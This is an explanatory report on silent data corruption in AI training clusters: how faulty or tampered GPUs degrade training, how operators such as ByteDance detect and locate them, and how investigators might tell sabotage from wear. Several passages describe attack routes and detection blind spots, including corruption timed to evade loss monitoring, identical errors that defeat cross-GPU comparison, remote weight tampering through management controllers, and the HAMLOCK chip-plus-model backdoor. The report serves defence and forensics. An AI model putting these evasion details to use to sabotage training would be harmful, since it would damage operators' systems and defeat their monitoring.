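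Attention proportions always add up to 1, so even a badly wrong query can't make the output enormous. It can only make the model attend to the wrong words, and the model's weights then adjust to that mistake. An error in the values can produce huge numbers, which are easy to see and which later scaling and correct updates gradually shrink. In the backward calculation, errors almost anywhere did similar damage.

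Lasting damage can be small. Xia and colleagues measured it against the differences between fault-free runs, whose final losses were within 0.0005 of each other, so even an error of no practical importance could stand out clearly. In a separate test on models of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, they corrupted ten values at nearly every step for about 800 steps. The final loss rose by only about 0.02, which is roughly a 2% worsening in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. These models were still early in training. When they corrupted 100,000 values each time instead, training broke down.

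### What engineers can see

Training loss is a poor way to detect corruption, because it can look normal even when many values are wrong. Zheng and colleagues altered a random 10% of the values in a training run, by 1% in one test and by 10% in another, and compared each with an unaltered run. The loss differed by less than 0.1 at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. They don't report how good the resulting models were, so the tests don't show whether the corruption was harmless.

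On real faulty GPUs, wrong values appeared long before the loss changed. Monitoring the loss caught only 16% of deliberately injected faults, after an average of 127 steps. Running the same job on 128 healthy GPUs instead of 64, a harmless change, shifted the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

Even an obvious jump in the loss isn't enough to identify its cause. In one case at ByteDance, engineers started a run from a checkpoint and the loss jumped. It jumped again when they restarted from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. At that point a software bug was a reasonable guess, because bugs usually recur at the same step. But the third and fourth runs were normal. Six of the ten runs had jumps (the first, second, fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth), and the later ones came at completely different steps from the first two. The engineers therefore stopped training and took the suspect machines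 offline to confirm that a GPU was defective.

Engineers have good reason to suspect software first, because hardware faults are rarer and produce the same symptoms. An unstable model design can also make the loss jump on healthy machines. Repeating the run may not identify the cause, because without bitwise determinism (a set-up in which healthy hardware gives identical bits every time), two runs on good GPUs will differ slightly. ByteDance's engineers needed several repeats before the pattern pointed to hardware. If the jumps had come once a month instead of in most runs, many teams would probably have restarted from a checkpoint without investigating further.

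### Could quiet corruption spoil a finished model?

The case for covert sabotage rests partly on the idea that silent corruption could make a rival's model noticeably worse. The experiments give this idea only limited support.

Small gradient errors seem too weak to disrupt a training run. On the worst server that Ma and colleagues tested, the gradient was wrong by up to 5.1%, but the loss still matched that of healthy hardware. If a fleet trained 1,000 copies of the model with similar gradients, an error of that size in one copy would shift the average gradient by only about 0.005%. To shift the average by 5.1%, a saboteur would need errors of that size in nearly every copy, all in the same direction. That would take far more faulty GPUs than the background rate would produce.

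Large errors do real damage, but they are easier to notice. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected short bursts of faults, the size of the weight updates jumped immediately, before the loss began to rise. An operator who records the update size can repeat the bad step or go back to a checkpoint. In their longer runs, recomputing suspicious steps brought the final loss back to its fault-free level. The saboteur would then have delayed the run without making the model worse.

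More damaging errors are therefore usually harder to hide. The query and key errors that Xia and colleagues studied are an exception, since they hardly disturbed the loss at first but lasted longest. An operator may also have nothing to compare a disappointing result with. A final loss of 3.34 is plainly bad next to a fault-free run's 3.26, but nobody trains a very expensive model twice to find out what the loss should have been, so engineers might blame the data or the design.

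A deliberate attacker might also do more harm per error than random faults do. The faults in these experiments were either natural or injected for research, and nobody tried to make them both harmful and hard to notice. One run failed because of a jump near its end, which suggests that good timing would help an attacker. However, the attacker would need to know what a device was calculating at the time, and would have trouble telling whether the damage had lasted. None of the experiments tested how much an attacker could achieve under these constraints.

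These results are also hard to extend to the largest models. In Ma and colleagues' pre-training runs on faulty hardware, errors accumulated for at most 2,500 steps on a single server. The injection experiments that report a final loss used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues used larger models, of 50 and 150 billion parameters, but injected faults to test detection methods, not to measure the quality of the finished model. A frontier run has far more healthy copies of the model to dilute an error, but also more time for errors to build up. Lei and colleagues observed real corruption on about 10,000 GPUs, but did not compare finished models with and without it.

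Most of the experiments measure loss, which is an average over a lot of text. A model could lose a specialised skill, such as writing code in an uncommon language, with little change in that average. A slightly higher loss might also make no difference to the model's users. Ma and colleagues did test question answering, but only after short fine-tuning runs that began from a healthy model.

A saboteur could more realistically delay a training run than secretly make the model worse. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU's errors show up in the loss once in 100 steps, finding it by the usual method of repeated runs takes about 3% of the computing needed for a full training run. If the errors show up only once in 10,000 steps, the search takes nearly as much computing as three full runs. Even then, retraining from a clean checkpoint adds only about 1.5% of a full run's computing. Most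 of the harm from a rare error could therefore come from the search for its cause, at least if the operator has no quicker way to find the GPU.

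## Finding the GPU that computes wrongly

When a training run goes wrong, an operator can stop it and run the chip maker's diagnostic tests on every GPU. These tests miss many faulty devices, so ByteDance has also built systems that check calculations during training, or that repeat the suspicious part of a run and compare the results. These systems can find a single bad GPU among thousands, often within hours, but they work much less well when every device makes the same mistake.

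### Vendor diagnostics

Vendor diagnostics run a fixed set of calculations and hardware checks on a GPU. NVIDIA calls its version Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD). A thorough test takes several hours per GPU, and the GPU can't be used for training during that time.

ByteDance's engineers have published three very different figures for recall, the share of faulty GPUs that a test finds. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 70% for EUD. Zheng and colleagues found 30% for NVIDIA's tools and less than 40% for two other stress tests: GPU-Burn, which runs heavy matrix multiplications continuously, and PEPPA-X, which searches for the inputs most likely to expose a fault. Lei and colleagues ran an unnamed vendor's tests on eight GPUs that had already corrupted training, and the tests found two of them.

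| Test | Faulty GPUs found | GPUs tested |
|---|---|---|
| EUD (Wan and colleagues) | 70% | Faulty GPUs in production, number not stated |
| NVIDIA's tools (Zheng and colleagues) | 30% | GPUs confirmed as faulty, probably 40 |
| GPU-Burn (Zheng and colleagues) | 20% | The same |
| PEPPA-X (Zheng and colleagues) | 37.5% | The same |
| Vendor tests (Lei and colleagues) | 25% | Eight GPUs that had passed strict stress tests |

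Lei and colleagues attribute their low figure to earlier screening. Suppose a fleet has 100 faulty GPUs and the diagnostics find 70 of them before training starts. If the operator later runs the same diagnostics on the 30 that went into service, it will probably find only a few, because the tests tend not to trigger those GPUs' faults. Recall could therefore be 70% for the whole fleet and 25% for the GPUs in service. Their figure also comes from only eight GPUs, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

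Something similar may explain the 30%. Many of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied were found because they disrupted real training, so faults that standard tests miss are probably overrepresented in the group. Nobody has a complete list of the faulty GPUs in a fleet, so any recall figure depends on how the operator compiled its list.

A test's recall matters when a suspect GPU passes. If an investigator thinks a GPU is 50% likely to be faulty, and the test never fails a healthy device, a pass lowers that probability to 23% at 70% recall, but only to 43% at 25% recall. Wan and colleagues report that the tests do sometimes fail healthy machines.

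Diagnostics miss faults mainly because many appear rarely and under narrow conditions. If a fault shows up once in *n* attempts, a test needs about 3*n* attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The rarest faults at ByteDance appear once in 100 million replays, so a test would have to repeat exactly the right calculation about 300 million times. In one case, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. NVIDIA calls these errors "highly elusive" in the abstract of a talk for the @Scale engineering conferences.

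Regular testing in service helps somewhat. Meta runs one set of tests during maintenance, which covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Another set runs alongside normal work for milliseconds to seconds at a time and covers the fleet in days. Meta reports that its Hardware Sentinel system, which looks for suspicious patterns in program failures instead of running tests, outperforms testing by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues applied the same approach to GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the faulty ones, and they write that it was too late by the time a GPU's logs looked abnormal.

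ByteDance also has every machine run one training step on a small reference model with fixed weights and a fixed input. Engineers remove any machine whose result differs by even one bit. This test resembles real work more closely than a stress test does, but it covers only one set of numbers.

### Checking a multiplication with a checksum

The training run's own numbers are the most likely to expose a fault, so it makes sense to check the calculations as they happen. Doing them all twice would roughly double the computation, but matrix multiplication can be checked with less.

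A matrix is a grid of numbers. Let A and B be two matrices, and let 1 stand for a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by a column of ones adds up each of its rows. In exact arithmetic it makes no difference which multiplication comes first, so:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

On the left, the GPU multiplies A by B and adds up each row of the result. On the right, it adds up each row of B first, then multiplies A by the resulting column of sums. For matrices of 2,000 by 2,000, the multiplication on the right takes 4 million individual multiplications, compared with 8 billion for the full product on the left.

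Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. For the other side, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that column gives:

- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Now suppose a faulty GPU returns 51 instead of 50. The second row of the product adds up to 94 instead of 93, so the error is in that row. The same check on the columns gives 73 instead of 72 for the second column, which locates the wrong entry. A checksum can still miss errors that cancel out, such as one entry that is 1 too high and another in the same row that is 1 too low.

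Rounding makes the check harder to use in training. Language models often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about eight binary digits of each number. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so rounding can move an entry by up to 1. In a row of 2,048 such entries, the errors partly cancel but typically still add up to about 26. An error of 10 in one entry is therefore hard to distinguish from normal rounding error in the row total. An alarm threshold low enough to catch it would cause constant false alarms.

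Lei and colleagues avoid much of this noise by calculating the checksum before rounding. The matrix units of modern GPUs add up products in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits only at the end, so the checksum can use the 32-bit values. In a test with artificial errors about as large as the usual 32-bit noise, this checksum caught 98% of them, while one calculated after rounding caught none. The later checksum did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger, and it never located a faulty GPU in ByteDance's real training runs.

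### AEGIS: a cheap check, then a careful one

ByteDance's count of 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs came from a monitoring system called AEGIS. It works in two stages, because a check with low enough overhead to run all the time isn't reliable enough to justify removing a GPU.

In its first stage, AEGIS looks for suspicious results during training. Its checks include checksums on matrix multiplication and attention, with an alarm threshold that rises and falls with recent rounding noise.

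Other checks use work that training already does twice. Training software often discards intermediate results from the forward calculation to save memory, then recomputes them for the backward one. AEGIS reduces the original and recomputed results to short fingerprints. If the fingerprints differ, at least one calculation went wrong. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, Seoul National University) also uses this repeated work as a check.

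The second stage confirms the error. For a recomputed result, comparing the two fingerprints is enough, because healthy hardware should have produced identical bits. A checksum alarm could be rounding noise, so AEGIS has to repeat the calculation. For most multiplications, it saves only the row with the largest discrepancy and the inputs needed to recalculate it. It recalculates the row while the GPU is waiting for data from another part of the pipeline, and reports an incident only if the bits differ.

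With checksums on every multiplication, AEGIS slowed training by an average of 1.6 to 2.4%, depending on the type of checksum. In production, ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of calculations, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%. On 10,000 GPUs over a 30-day month, a 0.86% slowdown uses about 62,000 GPU-hours. Running a four-hour diagnostic on each of those GPUs would use 40,000 GPU-hours, so continuous monitoring takes about as much GPU time as testing the whole fleet one and a half times a month.

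The fingerprints accounted for 12 of the 18 incidents, and the checksums and related warnings for the other six. When Lei and colleagues retested the eight faulty GPUs that had mostly passed the vendor tests, AEGIS found all eight within ten training runs each, although no single type of check was enough. AEGIS had probably found most of these GPUs in the first place, so this result gives little information about the faulty GPUs it misses.

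AEGIS may miss GPUs that are consistently wrong. It apparently repeats a suspicious calculation on the same GPU, since its main checks require no extra communication between devices. If so, a GPU that returns the same wrong answer both times would pass. All the errors that Lei and colleagues observed were intermittent. GPU faults may usually behave that way, but the result may also be partly because AEGIS is best at confirming intermittent errors. Zheng and colleagues, who compared GPUs with one another, did find some that were wrong in every replay.

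### Narrowing the search by groups

If nothing raised an alarm during training, engineers have to work backwards from a symptom, such as a NaN in the loss. ByteDance automates this with ByteRobust, which Wan and colleagues describe. It first runs diagnostics on the GPUs and the network. If those find nothing, it restarts the job, and if the problem returns, it undoes recent changes to the code. If that fails too, it replays the training job on groups of machines.

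Removing machines flagged by routine health checks resolved 32.5% of failures across 19 large training jobs. A simple restart resolved 22.7%, undoing code changes resolved 9.2%, and only 1.2% needed the group replay. Trying the fixes in this order resumes training quickly, but a successful restart doesn't show whether the cause was, for example, a brief network fault or a defective GPU that may compute wrongly again next week.

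For the group replay, ByteRobust divides the machines in two ways. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first division puts neighbours in groups of four (0 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on), and the replay goes wrong only in the group of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The second division puts every sixth machine together, and the error appears in the group of 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 is the only one in both bad groups.

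Meta uses a simpler method for NaN errors, repeatedly halving the cluster and running a short training job on each part. Finding one machine among 1,024 takes ten halvings, and the error has to reappear each time. Meta warns that it may not, because an error can depend on the data, temperature and electrical conditions.

ByteRobust's method needs fewer rounds, but it assumes that only one machine is faulty. If machines 2 and 13 were both faulty, two groups would fail in each division, and the failing groups would overlap at machines 1, 2, 13 and 14. Engineers would then suspect four machines, two of which were healthy. Wan and colleagues say that an incident of silent corruption typically involves one machine, so the assumption is reasonable for ordinary faults but less safe if somebody may have damaged several machines.

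In two production jobs, ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes, and at most two hours, to deal with a NaN error, from locating the problem to restarting training. It took about a minute and a half for the most common type of GPU software error.

### Making a run repeat exactly

A replay is useful only if healthy GPUs give the same result every time, and by default they don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

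A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, which can finish in a different order each time. If a network connection fails, the communication software may also send gradients by another route and add them in a different order. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job over five network layouts, and the loss differed noticeably between them. Without bitwise determinism, an investigator who sees two results disagree can't tell whether a GPU is faulty or the order changed.

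To make a replay repeat the original calculations, ByteDance fixes the order of additions on each GPU and between GPUs, and turns off software features that choose a calculation method while running. Training can still use random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, as long as the replay uses the same ones. These settings also have to be on during the original run, or the replay would not reproduce the calculations that went wrong.

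Zheng and colleagues found that all this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The difference in step time may be larger for other operators, since ByteDance had to rewrite some operations to make them repeatable.

### SDCHunter: two copies, then one tensor

When training is bitwise deterministic, ByteDance's diagnostic system SDCHunter can search for a faulty GPU in two phases. The search starts when engineers notice something odd, such as a jump in the loss.

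In the first phase, SDCHunter divides the copies of the model into two halves and gives both the same training data. Each group of GPUs in one half has a counterpart in the other that should produce identical results. SDCHunter compares the results by hashing, which reduces a large block of numbers to a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the numbers do. To save time, it hashes only the results that pass from one stage of the pipeline to the next.

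If two counterparts disagree, one of them is faulty, but the comparison doesn't show which. SDCHunter then runs a third copy on spare healthy machines and checks which of the two results the third one matches. Engineers remove the faulty group and resume training from a clean checkpoint. This phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and training can resume within an hour.

The second phase runs offline. SDCHunter repeats the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and this time it hashes every intermediate tensor (a block of numbers that one operation passes to another). Suppose the first 40 tensors match and the 41st doesn't. Many later tensors will probably be wrong too, because they depend on the 41st, so only the first mismatch helps locate the fault. The GPU that produced it is probably the faulty one. This phase adds less than an hour, including repeated replays to confirm the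 fault.

Checking every operation on the whole cluster would be far too slow. In one test, it added 684% to the running time, compared with 4.3% for checking only where GPUs communicate. Detailed measurement can also make a fault harder to find. It reduced the error rate on two faulty GPUs, probably by changing the timing of the calculations.

Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter found all the GPUs they had confirmed as faulty, but SDCHunter had probably helped to confirm many of them. The test with artificial errors is fairer. SDCHunter caught 91% of those, after three steps on average.

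A GPU that seldom errs takes longer to find. If it corrupts a proportion *p* of training steps, the chance of seeing at least one error in a replay of 100 steps is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

A 100-step replay has a 63% chance of exposing a GPU that corrupts one step in 100. If the GPU corrupts one step in 10,000, the chance is about 1%, so a clean replay is very weak evidence that the GPU works correctly. Hashing still takes far less compute than watching the loss, because it detects an error immediately instead of waiting for the loss to change.

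The diagnosis times probably don't apply to the rarest faults. One GPU could run 100 million replays in an hour only if each took at most 36 microseconds.

### When every device makes the same mistake

Comparing GPUs works well against ordinary wear because two worn GPUs are unlikely to make exactly the same error at the same moment. Even if several are faulty, SDCHunter can identify them as long as their wrong results differ. But if every GPU calculates 3 × 4 as 13, both halves of the cluster return 13, the hashes match, and the replay detects no error.

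Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method assumes that at least one copy is healthy, and they consider identical errors in all copies unlikely. That is reasonable for independent faults, but tampering with software or firmware that every device shares could produce identical errors, and so could an innocent design bug. The Fast16 malware is a precedent for deliberate tampering that made wrong results agree across a site.

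A checksum may catch an error that all the GPUs share, because it checks the result against a rule of arithmetic, not against another GPU. If every GPU returned 51 instead of 50 in the earlier example, the row would still add up to 94 instead of 93. But if AEGIS then repeated the calculation on a GPU with the same error, it would get 51 again and might classify the alarm as a rounding error. Checksums also test only whether the GPU multiplied its inputs correctly, so they would not detect tampered software that had changed the inputs beforehand.

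The investigator therefore needs a reference that doesn't share the problem. In such a case, Zheng and colleagues fall back on machines known to be good and on vendor diagnostics. An operator could also keep the hashes from an early part of training and replay that part later with the same software. If the hashes differ, something has changed since then, but the replay would not reveal tampering present from the start.

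A different make of chip would be more independent, but it would round differently, so its results wouldn't match bit for bit even if both chips were healthy. The investigator could look only for discrepancies larger than the rounding differences, and might miss a subtle error.

Meta describes a more continuous defence, in which separate "shadow" machines repeat training steps at random times. If a shadow machine's result differs from the live machine's, training stops while engineers investigate both machines. This could expose tampering confined to the main cluster, provided the shadow machines don't get their software and firmware from the same compromised source. Meta says the method requires major changes to the training software and a lot of extra infrastructure.

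### When the hardware is not to blame

A mismatch doesn't prove that a GPU is defective. One of AEGIS's alarms, for instance, came from a bug in the training software.

At least one developer besides ByteDance has seen this. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another team's training of two language models, describes hash checks that mainly catch errors from defective GPUs. The checks also exposed bugs in the team's training software, including cases where copies of the model had diverged. The report attributes some bugs to data races, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Errors from a data race can come and go, much like those from an intermittent hardware fault.

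Visible symptoms are no easier to interpret. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of incidents in large training jobs over one month. The infrastructure caused three of the four NaN errors and 21 of the 62 illegal memory accesses, and the engineers' code caused the rest.

The best way to tell whether hardware or software is causing an error is to change one and keep the other the same. If one GPU produces the error and others run the same program correctly, that GPU is probably faulty. If every GPU that runs the program produces the error, the program is more likely the cause. The rest of the server needs checking too, since Zheng and colleagues occasionally traced silent corruption to a CPU.

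A GPU's history can be misleading because a fault may exist before it causes obvious errors. The Laguna team found that one defective machine had taken part in earlier training runs but caused only subtle symptoms, because the numbers passing through the model were smaller in those runs. An investigator who knew only when the obvious errors began might look for somebody who had touched the machine that week, even though the fault was older.

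These methods can identify a GPU, the operation it gets wrong, and sometimes the circuit responsible. They don't explain why that circuit fails, and finding out may require removing and inspecting the part. The operator should save the calculation that exposed the fault, so that others can repeat the test, and record the GPU's settings before running more diagnostics. At ByteDance, EUD once removed a clock-speed limit that engineers had set, and the GPUs ran slower afterwards. An investigator who found the changed setting could have mistaken it for tampering.

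## Examining hardware for signs of tampering

Once engineers know which GPU computes wrongly, they want to remove it and resume training, but an investigator wants it kept exactly as it was when it failed. A restart, a repair or an update to its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device to control it) can erase evidence of tampering.

The operator can usually do both, because only the suspect hardware has to stay out of service. Shelving one GPU for a year wastes 8,760 GPU-hours, less than stopping 10,000 GPUs for an hour. At ByteDance's rate of new faults, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would have to shelve about 325 a year, or 0.3% of the fleet. The operator could probably afford to keep them all, but not to send them all to a laboratory.

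Normal procedures don't help much, because they exist to get training running again, and security teams don't seem to have a standard alternative. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had experts from industry, government and civil society rank possible security projects by cost-effectiveness, and developing incident-response playbooks for AI supply chains came third.

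### What to keep

Some evidence disappears when the power goes off, including the weights and programs in the GPU's working memory. If the server is still running, engineers should copy these before they restart or unplug anything. After that, they should keep:

- The GPU itself, sealed and labelled, along with its server if a spare can take over. Further stress tests should wait, because they can worsen a worn circuit or change the GPU's settings.
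- The firmware and settings of the GPU and of the server's other components, copied before anyone updates them.
- The GPU's history, including its delivery date, position in the building, temperatures, power use, past errors and repairs.
- The failing input, with the program and the model weights in use at the time.
- A record of who handled the GPU, when and where, starting with its delivery.

The settings to copy include those designed to be permanent, because even these can sometimes be changed. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher with physical access to an Nvidia chip changed settings that the company had designed to be unchangeable.

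A GPU's history may also have gaps. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* describes a flaw in an Nvidia tool that records GPUs' power use, memory use and errors. An outsider could crash the tool without logging in. Researchers found more than 2,000 GPU servers that exposed it to the internet, including hundreds at risk from the flaw. Nvidia has since fixed it. A missing day in the log could therefore mean an attacker stopped the recording, but monitoring software also crashes by accident. A separate record, such as readings from the building's power meters, would help fill the gap.

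The model matters as well as the chip, because some tampering needs both to work. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an experimental attack that researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida split between a model and an altered chip. With both parts present, the simplest version misclassified every image that contained a chosen trigger. The model alone misclassified fewer than 1% of those images, and two tools for finding tampered models detected no tampering.

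HAMLOCK targets finished image classifiers on specialised chips in products such as phones and cars, so it doesn't show that the same attack would work in a training fleet. But an investigator who kept only the chip or only the model would have found no sign of the HAMLOCK attack.

### Kinds of tampering and their traces

The table compares the broad ways in which somebody could degrade a GPU's results on purpose.

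| Kind of tampering | Access it needs | What it shares with natural faults | Trace that could set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered design or manufacture | The design files, the factory or a supplier | Wrong results in one operation, perhaps only on certain numbers | A circuit that differs from the design |
| Altered firmware | The update system, the supplier or the device | Errors that come and go, or vanish after a restart | Firmware that differs from the manufacturer's copy, or that causes the same errors on a healthy GPU |
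| Compromised management controller | The management network or the server's supplier | Odd clock speeds, fan speeds or restarts | Logins or changes of settings that no member of staff can explain |
| Induced memory errors | The ability to run programs on the GPU or to reach its memory | Flipped bits | Errors that appear only while a particular program or user is active |
| Stress that speeds ageing | Long-term control of workloads, settings or cooling | Real wear | Logs of unusual heat, voltage or load, or wear too advanced for the GPU's age |
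| Disturbed power or cooling | The building's equipment or its controls | Errors in hot or heavily loaded GPUs | Errors that follow a rack or a power line, or independent sensors that contradict the building's own readings |

Most of these traces can also have innocent explanations. A blocked air vent can cause errors throughout a rack, and a technician may forget to record a settings change. An altered circuit would be the strongest evidence of tampering, because wear can break or slow a connection but doesn't replace one logic circuit with another.

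Forced ageing is probably the hardest kind of tampering to prove. The damage is real wear, so even a perfect image of the chip may look like one of a GPU that aged in normal use. The evidence would have to come from the logs, and an operator who runs its GPUs very hard would have similar logs without any sabotage.

### Moving the GPU to another server

The simplest check is to move the suspect GPU to a server known to be good, put a healthy GPU in its old place, and run the failing calculation on both. If the error moves with the suspect GPU, the cause is in that GPU or its stored firmware. If the replacement GPU makes the error, the cause is in the old server, possibly in its processor, power supply or management controller (a small computer that lets staff operate the server remotely).

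If the error disappears from both servers, the fault might occur only in the heat of the old server, or the restart might have hidden it, as happened for a month with one of ByteDance's GPUs. Engineers can rule out the restart by restarting the GPU in its original server and testing it there before moving it. If it still fails after the restart and then works in the new server, the old server is a more likely cause.

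They also need to test for long enough. A GPU that averages one error a day has about a 5% chance of running for three days without one, so an afternoon without errors in a new server is very weak evidence that the GPU is sound.

Moving the GPU to another server shows whether the fault is in the GPU, but not whether anyone caused it. A worn GPU and one with an altered circuit would both keep producing errors after the move.

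### Wrong results from a healthy GPU

A GPU can also work perfectly and still produce bad results if somebody changes the numbers it works on. Eclypsium researchers demonstrated this in October 2026 by remotely altering a model's weights on an Nvidia platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. They greatly increased the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute.

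The attacker needed network access to the server's management controller or to its data processing unit (DPU), a chip that helps run the data centre. Two independent experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one compared it to other known attacks on computer memory.

Nvidia replied that strong memory protections can block such attacks, which is mostly compatible with the finding. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says how well they work depends on how operators configure and use them. The demonstration is evidence that a badly configured server is vulnerable, but it doesn't show how many AI companies run their servers that way. It also targeted models answering questions, whereas an attacker who wanted to spoil a training run would have to do lasting damage without the engineers noticing.

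If somebody altered one copy of a model's weights during a training run, swapping the GPU would not reveal the tampering, because the GPU would have calculated correctly with the altered weights. Comparing copies of the model would work better, because the altered copy would differ from the rest. A memory fault could also make one copy differ, but it would be unlikely to push one particular answer in one direction.

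Engineers would also need to examine the management controller and the DPU, and wiping the server might not clean them. Binarly, a company that sells firmware security, announced research on two flaws in the management controllers of Supermicro servers. According to its press release, malicious firmware can survive the standard process of preparing a server for reuse. If so, a server that engineers use as a clean comparison may be compromised, and evidence in the controller may still be there after a routine reinstallation.

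### Checking the firmware

Attestation is a way to check a device's firmware remotely. The device sends a signed report of the firmware it is running, which the investigator compares with a reference from the manufacturer. It typically works like this:

1. When the device starts, a small program built into the chip calculates a hash of the firmware and stores it.
2. The investigator's computer sends the device a new random number.
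3. The device signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key that the manufacturer placed in the chip.
4. The investigator's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the manufacturer's reference for that firmware version.

The random number stops an attacker from recording a good report and resending it later. The signature shows that the report came from a chip with a genuine key.

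Each device needs its own attestation report, so a clean result from the GPU gives no information about the management controller or the network cards. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* (2025), part of its attestation guide, lists support in the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 networking products. BlueField-3 is a DPU, the kind of component that Eclypsium identified as a way for attackers to get in.

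Attestation can provide good evidence that somebody changed the firmware, although a mismatch can also mean that a technician installed a test version or that the reference list is out of date. A match is less informative. The hash usually describes the firmware as it was at startup, so it may miss a later change in memory. An attacker with a stolen password may not need to alter the firmware. If the manufacturer supplied malicious firmware, it would match the reference. An attacker who has compromised the program that calculates the hash can make the device report any hash they want.

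A more direct test is to load the suspect firmware onto a healthy GPU of the same model, isolated from the network, and repeat the failing calculation. If the healthy GPU makes the same error, and stops once it runs the manufacturer's version, the firmware is almost certainly responsible. Investigators should read the suspect firmware straight from the storage chip where possible, because compromised firmware could supply a clean copy if they request one through the device.

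This test can't distinguish a saboteur's change from a programmer's mistake. For that, somebody has to read the altered code and work out what it does. Code that changes results only in large training runs, for example, would be hard to explain as an accident.

### Electrical failure analysis

If the error stays with the GPU and the firmware is genuine, the circuitry is the likely cause. Engineers start failure analysis with electrical tests, varying the voltage, temperature and clock speed to see how the error rate changes.

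Running a chip at different clock speeds can help distinguish a slow connection from a circuit that performs the wrong logical operation, because every signal has to arrive before the next clock tick. At 1 gigahertz, ticks are 1 nanosecond apart. If wear has slowed a connection so that its signal takes 1.05 nanoseconds, the next circuit reads an old value and the result can be wrong. At 900 megahertz, ticks are 1.11 nanoseconds apart, so the signal arrives in time and the error disappears. A circuit that performs the wrong operation would give the wrong answer at either speed.

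An error that disappears at lower speeds suggests a slow connection, while one that persists under all conditions suggests a wrong or broken circuit. Neither result shows whether the cause was deliberate, because an ordinary design bug also persists at every speed, and a deliberate alteration can weaken a circuit without changing its logic. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) cites earlier work on chip alterations that reduce reliability.

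The laboratory then tries to find the physical defect. A leaking circuit may give off a little extra heat, which a sensitive infrared camera can locate. Technicians can cut through the chip at that point and look for cracks, or for gaps where current has moved the metal.

Finding such a gap would show how the GPU failed and make sabotage less likely, though it couldn't exclude forced ageing. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because a fault that appears once in millions of calculations may never occur in the laboratory, and cutting in the wrong place can destroy the evidence. In the ByteDance cases that Zheng and colleagues collected, the vendor's analysis suggested only that resistance had changed, which didn't fully explain the failures.

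The vendor is usually best placed to do this work because it has the test programs and knows where each circuit is, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. In a dispute between states, investigators would probably want a second laboratory to watch or repeat the tests, which is difficult when there is only one defective chip.

### Can a microscope find an altered circuit?

The last examination compares the chip's physical structure with its design. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether images can reveal a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a circuit.

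In 2013 Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson described a trojan made by changing the dopants in a chip's existing transistors, without adding circuitry or altering the wiring. Dopants are small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* quotes the researchers' claim that such changes resist both detailed optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip", one known to be good. They demonstrated this on two designs, including that of a random number generator in some Intel processors. They did not claim that anyone had tampered with Intel's chips.

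Becker (2013) also asks in his slides where an investigator would get a golden chip, meaning one known to be unaltered. If the factory altered every chip, comparing two of them would reveal no difference.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) replied that investigators can see dopants with the right microscope. They removed a chip's upper layers and examined what remained with an optical microscope, a scanning electron microscope (SEM) and an ion beam. Under the SEM or the ion beam, areas with different dopants looked different because they responded differently to the beam's charge. The team tested a chip that used the same principle to prevent copying, rather than Becker's trojan itself, but the result still undermines the idea that such changes are invisible.

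Inspecting a chip for tampering can be expensive when it requires images of the contact layer, which lies just above the transistors. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality images of this layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether a whole chip could be checked for tampering. They used four chips from different manufacturing generations, or nodes: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), where smaller numbers mean smaller circuits. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they could not alter finished chips, so one member of the team changed the design files instead. The others then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

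They took several thousand SEM images and used software to compare each standard cell, a small ready-made circuit that performs one logical operation, with the design. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip, the newest of the four, where a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million.

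At a rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, people can check the alarms on a small chip by hand. On a chip with a billion cells, the same rate would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and a saboteur might have changed only a few cells.

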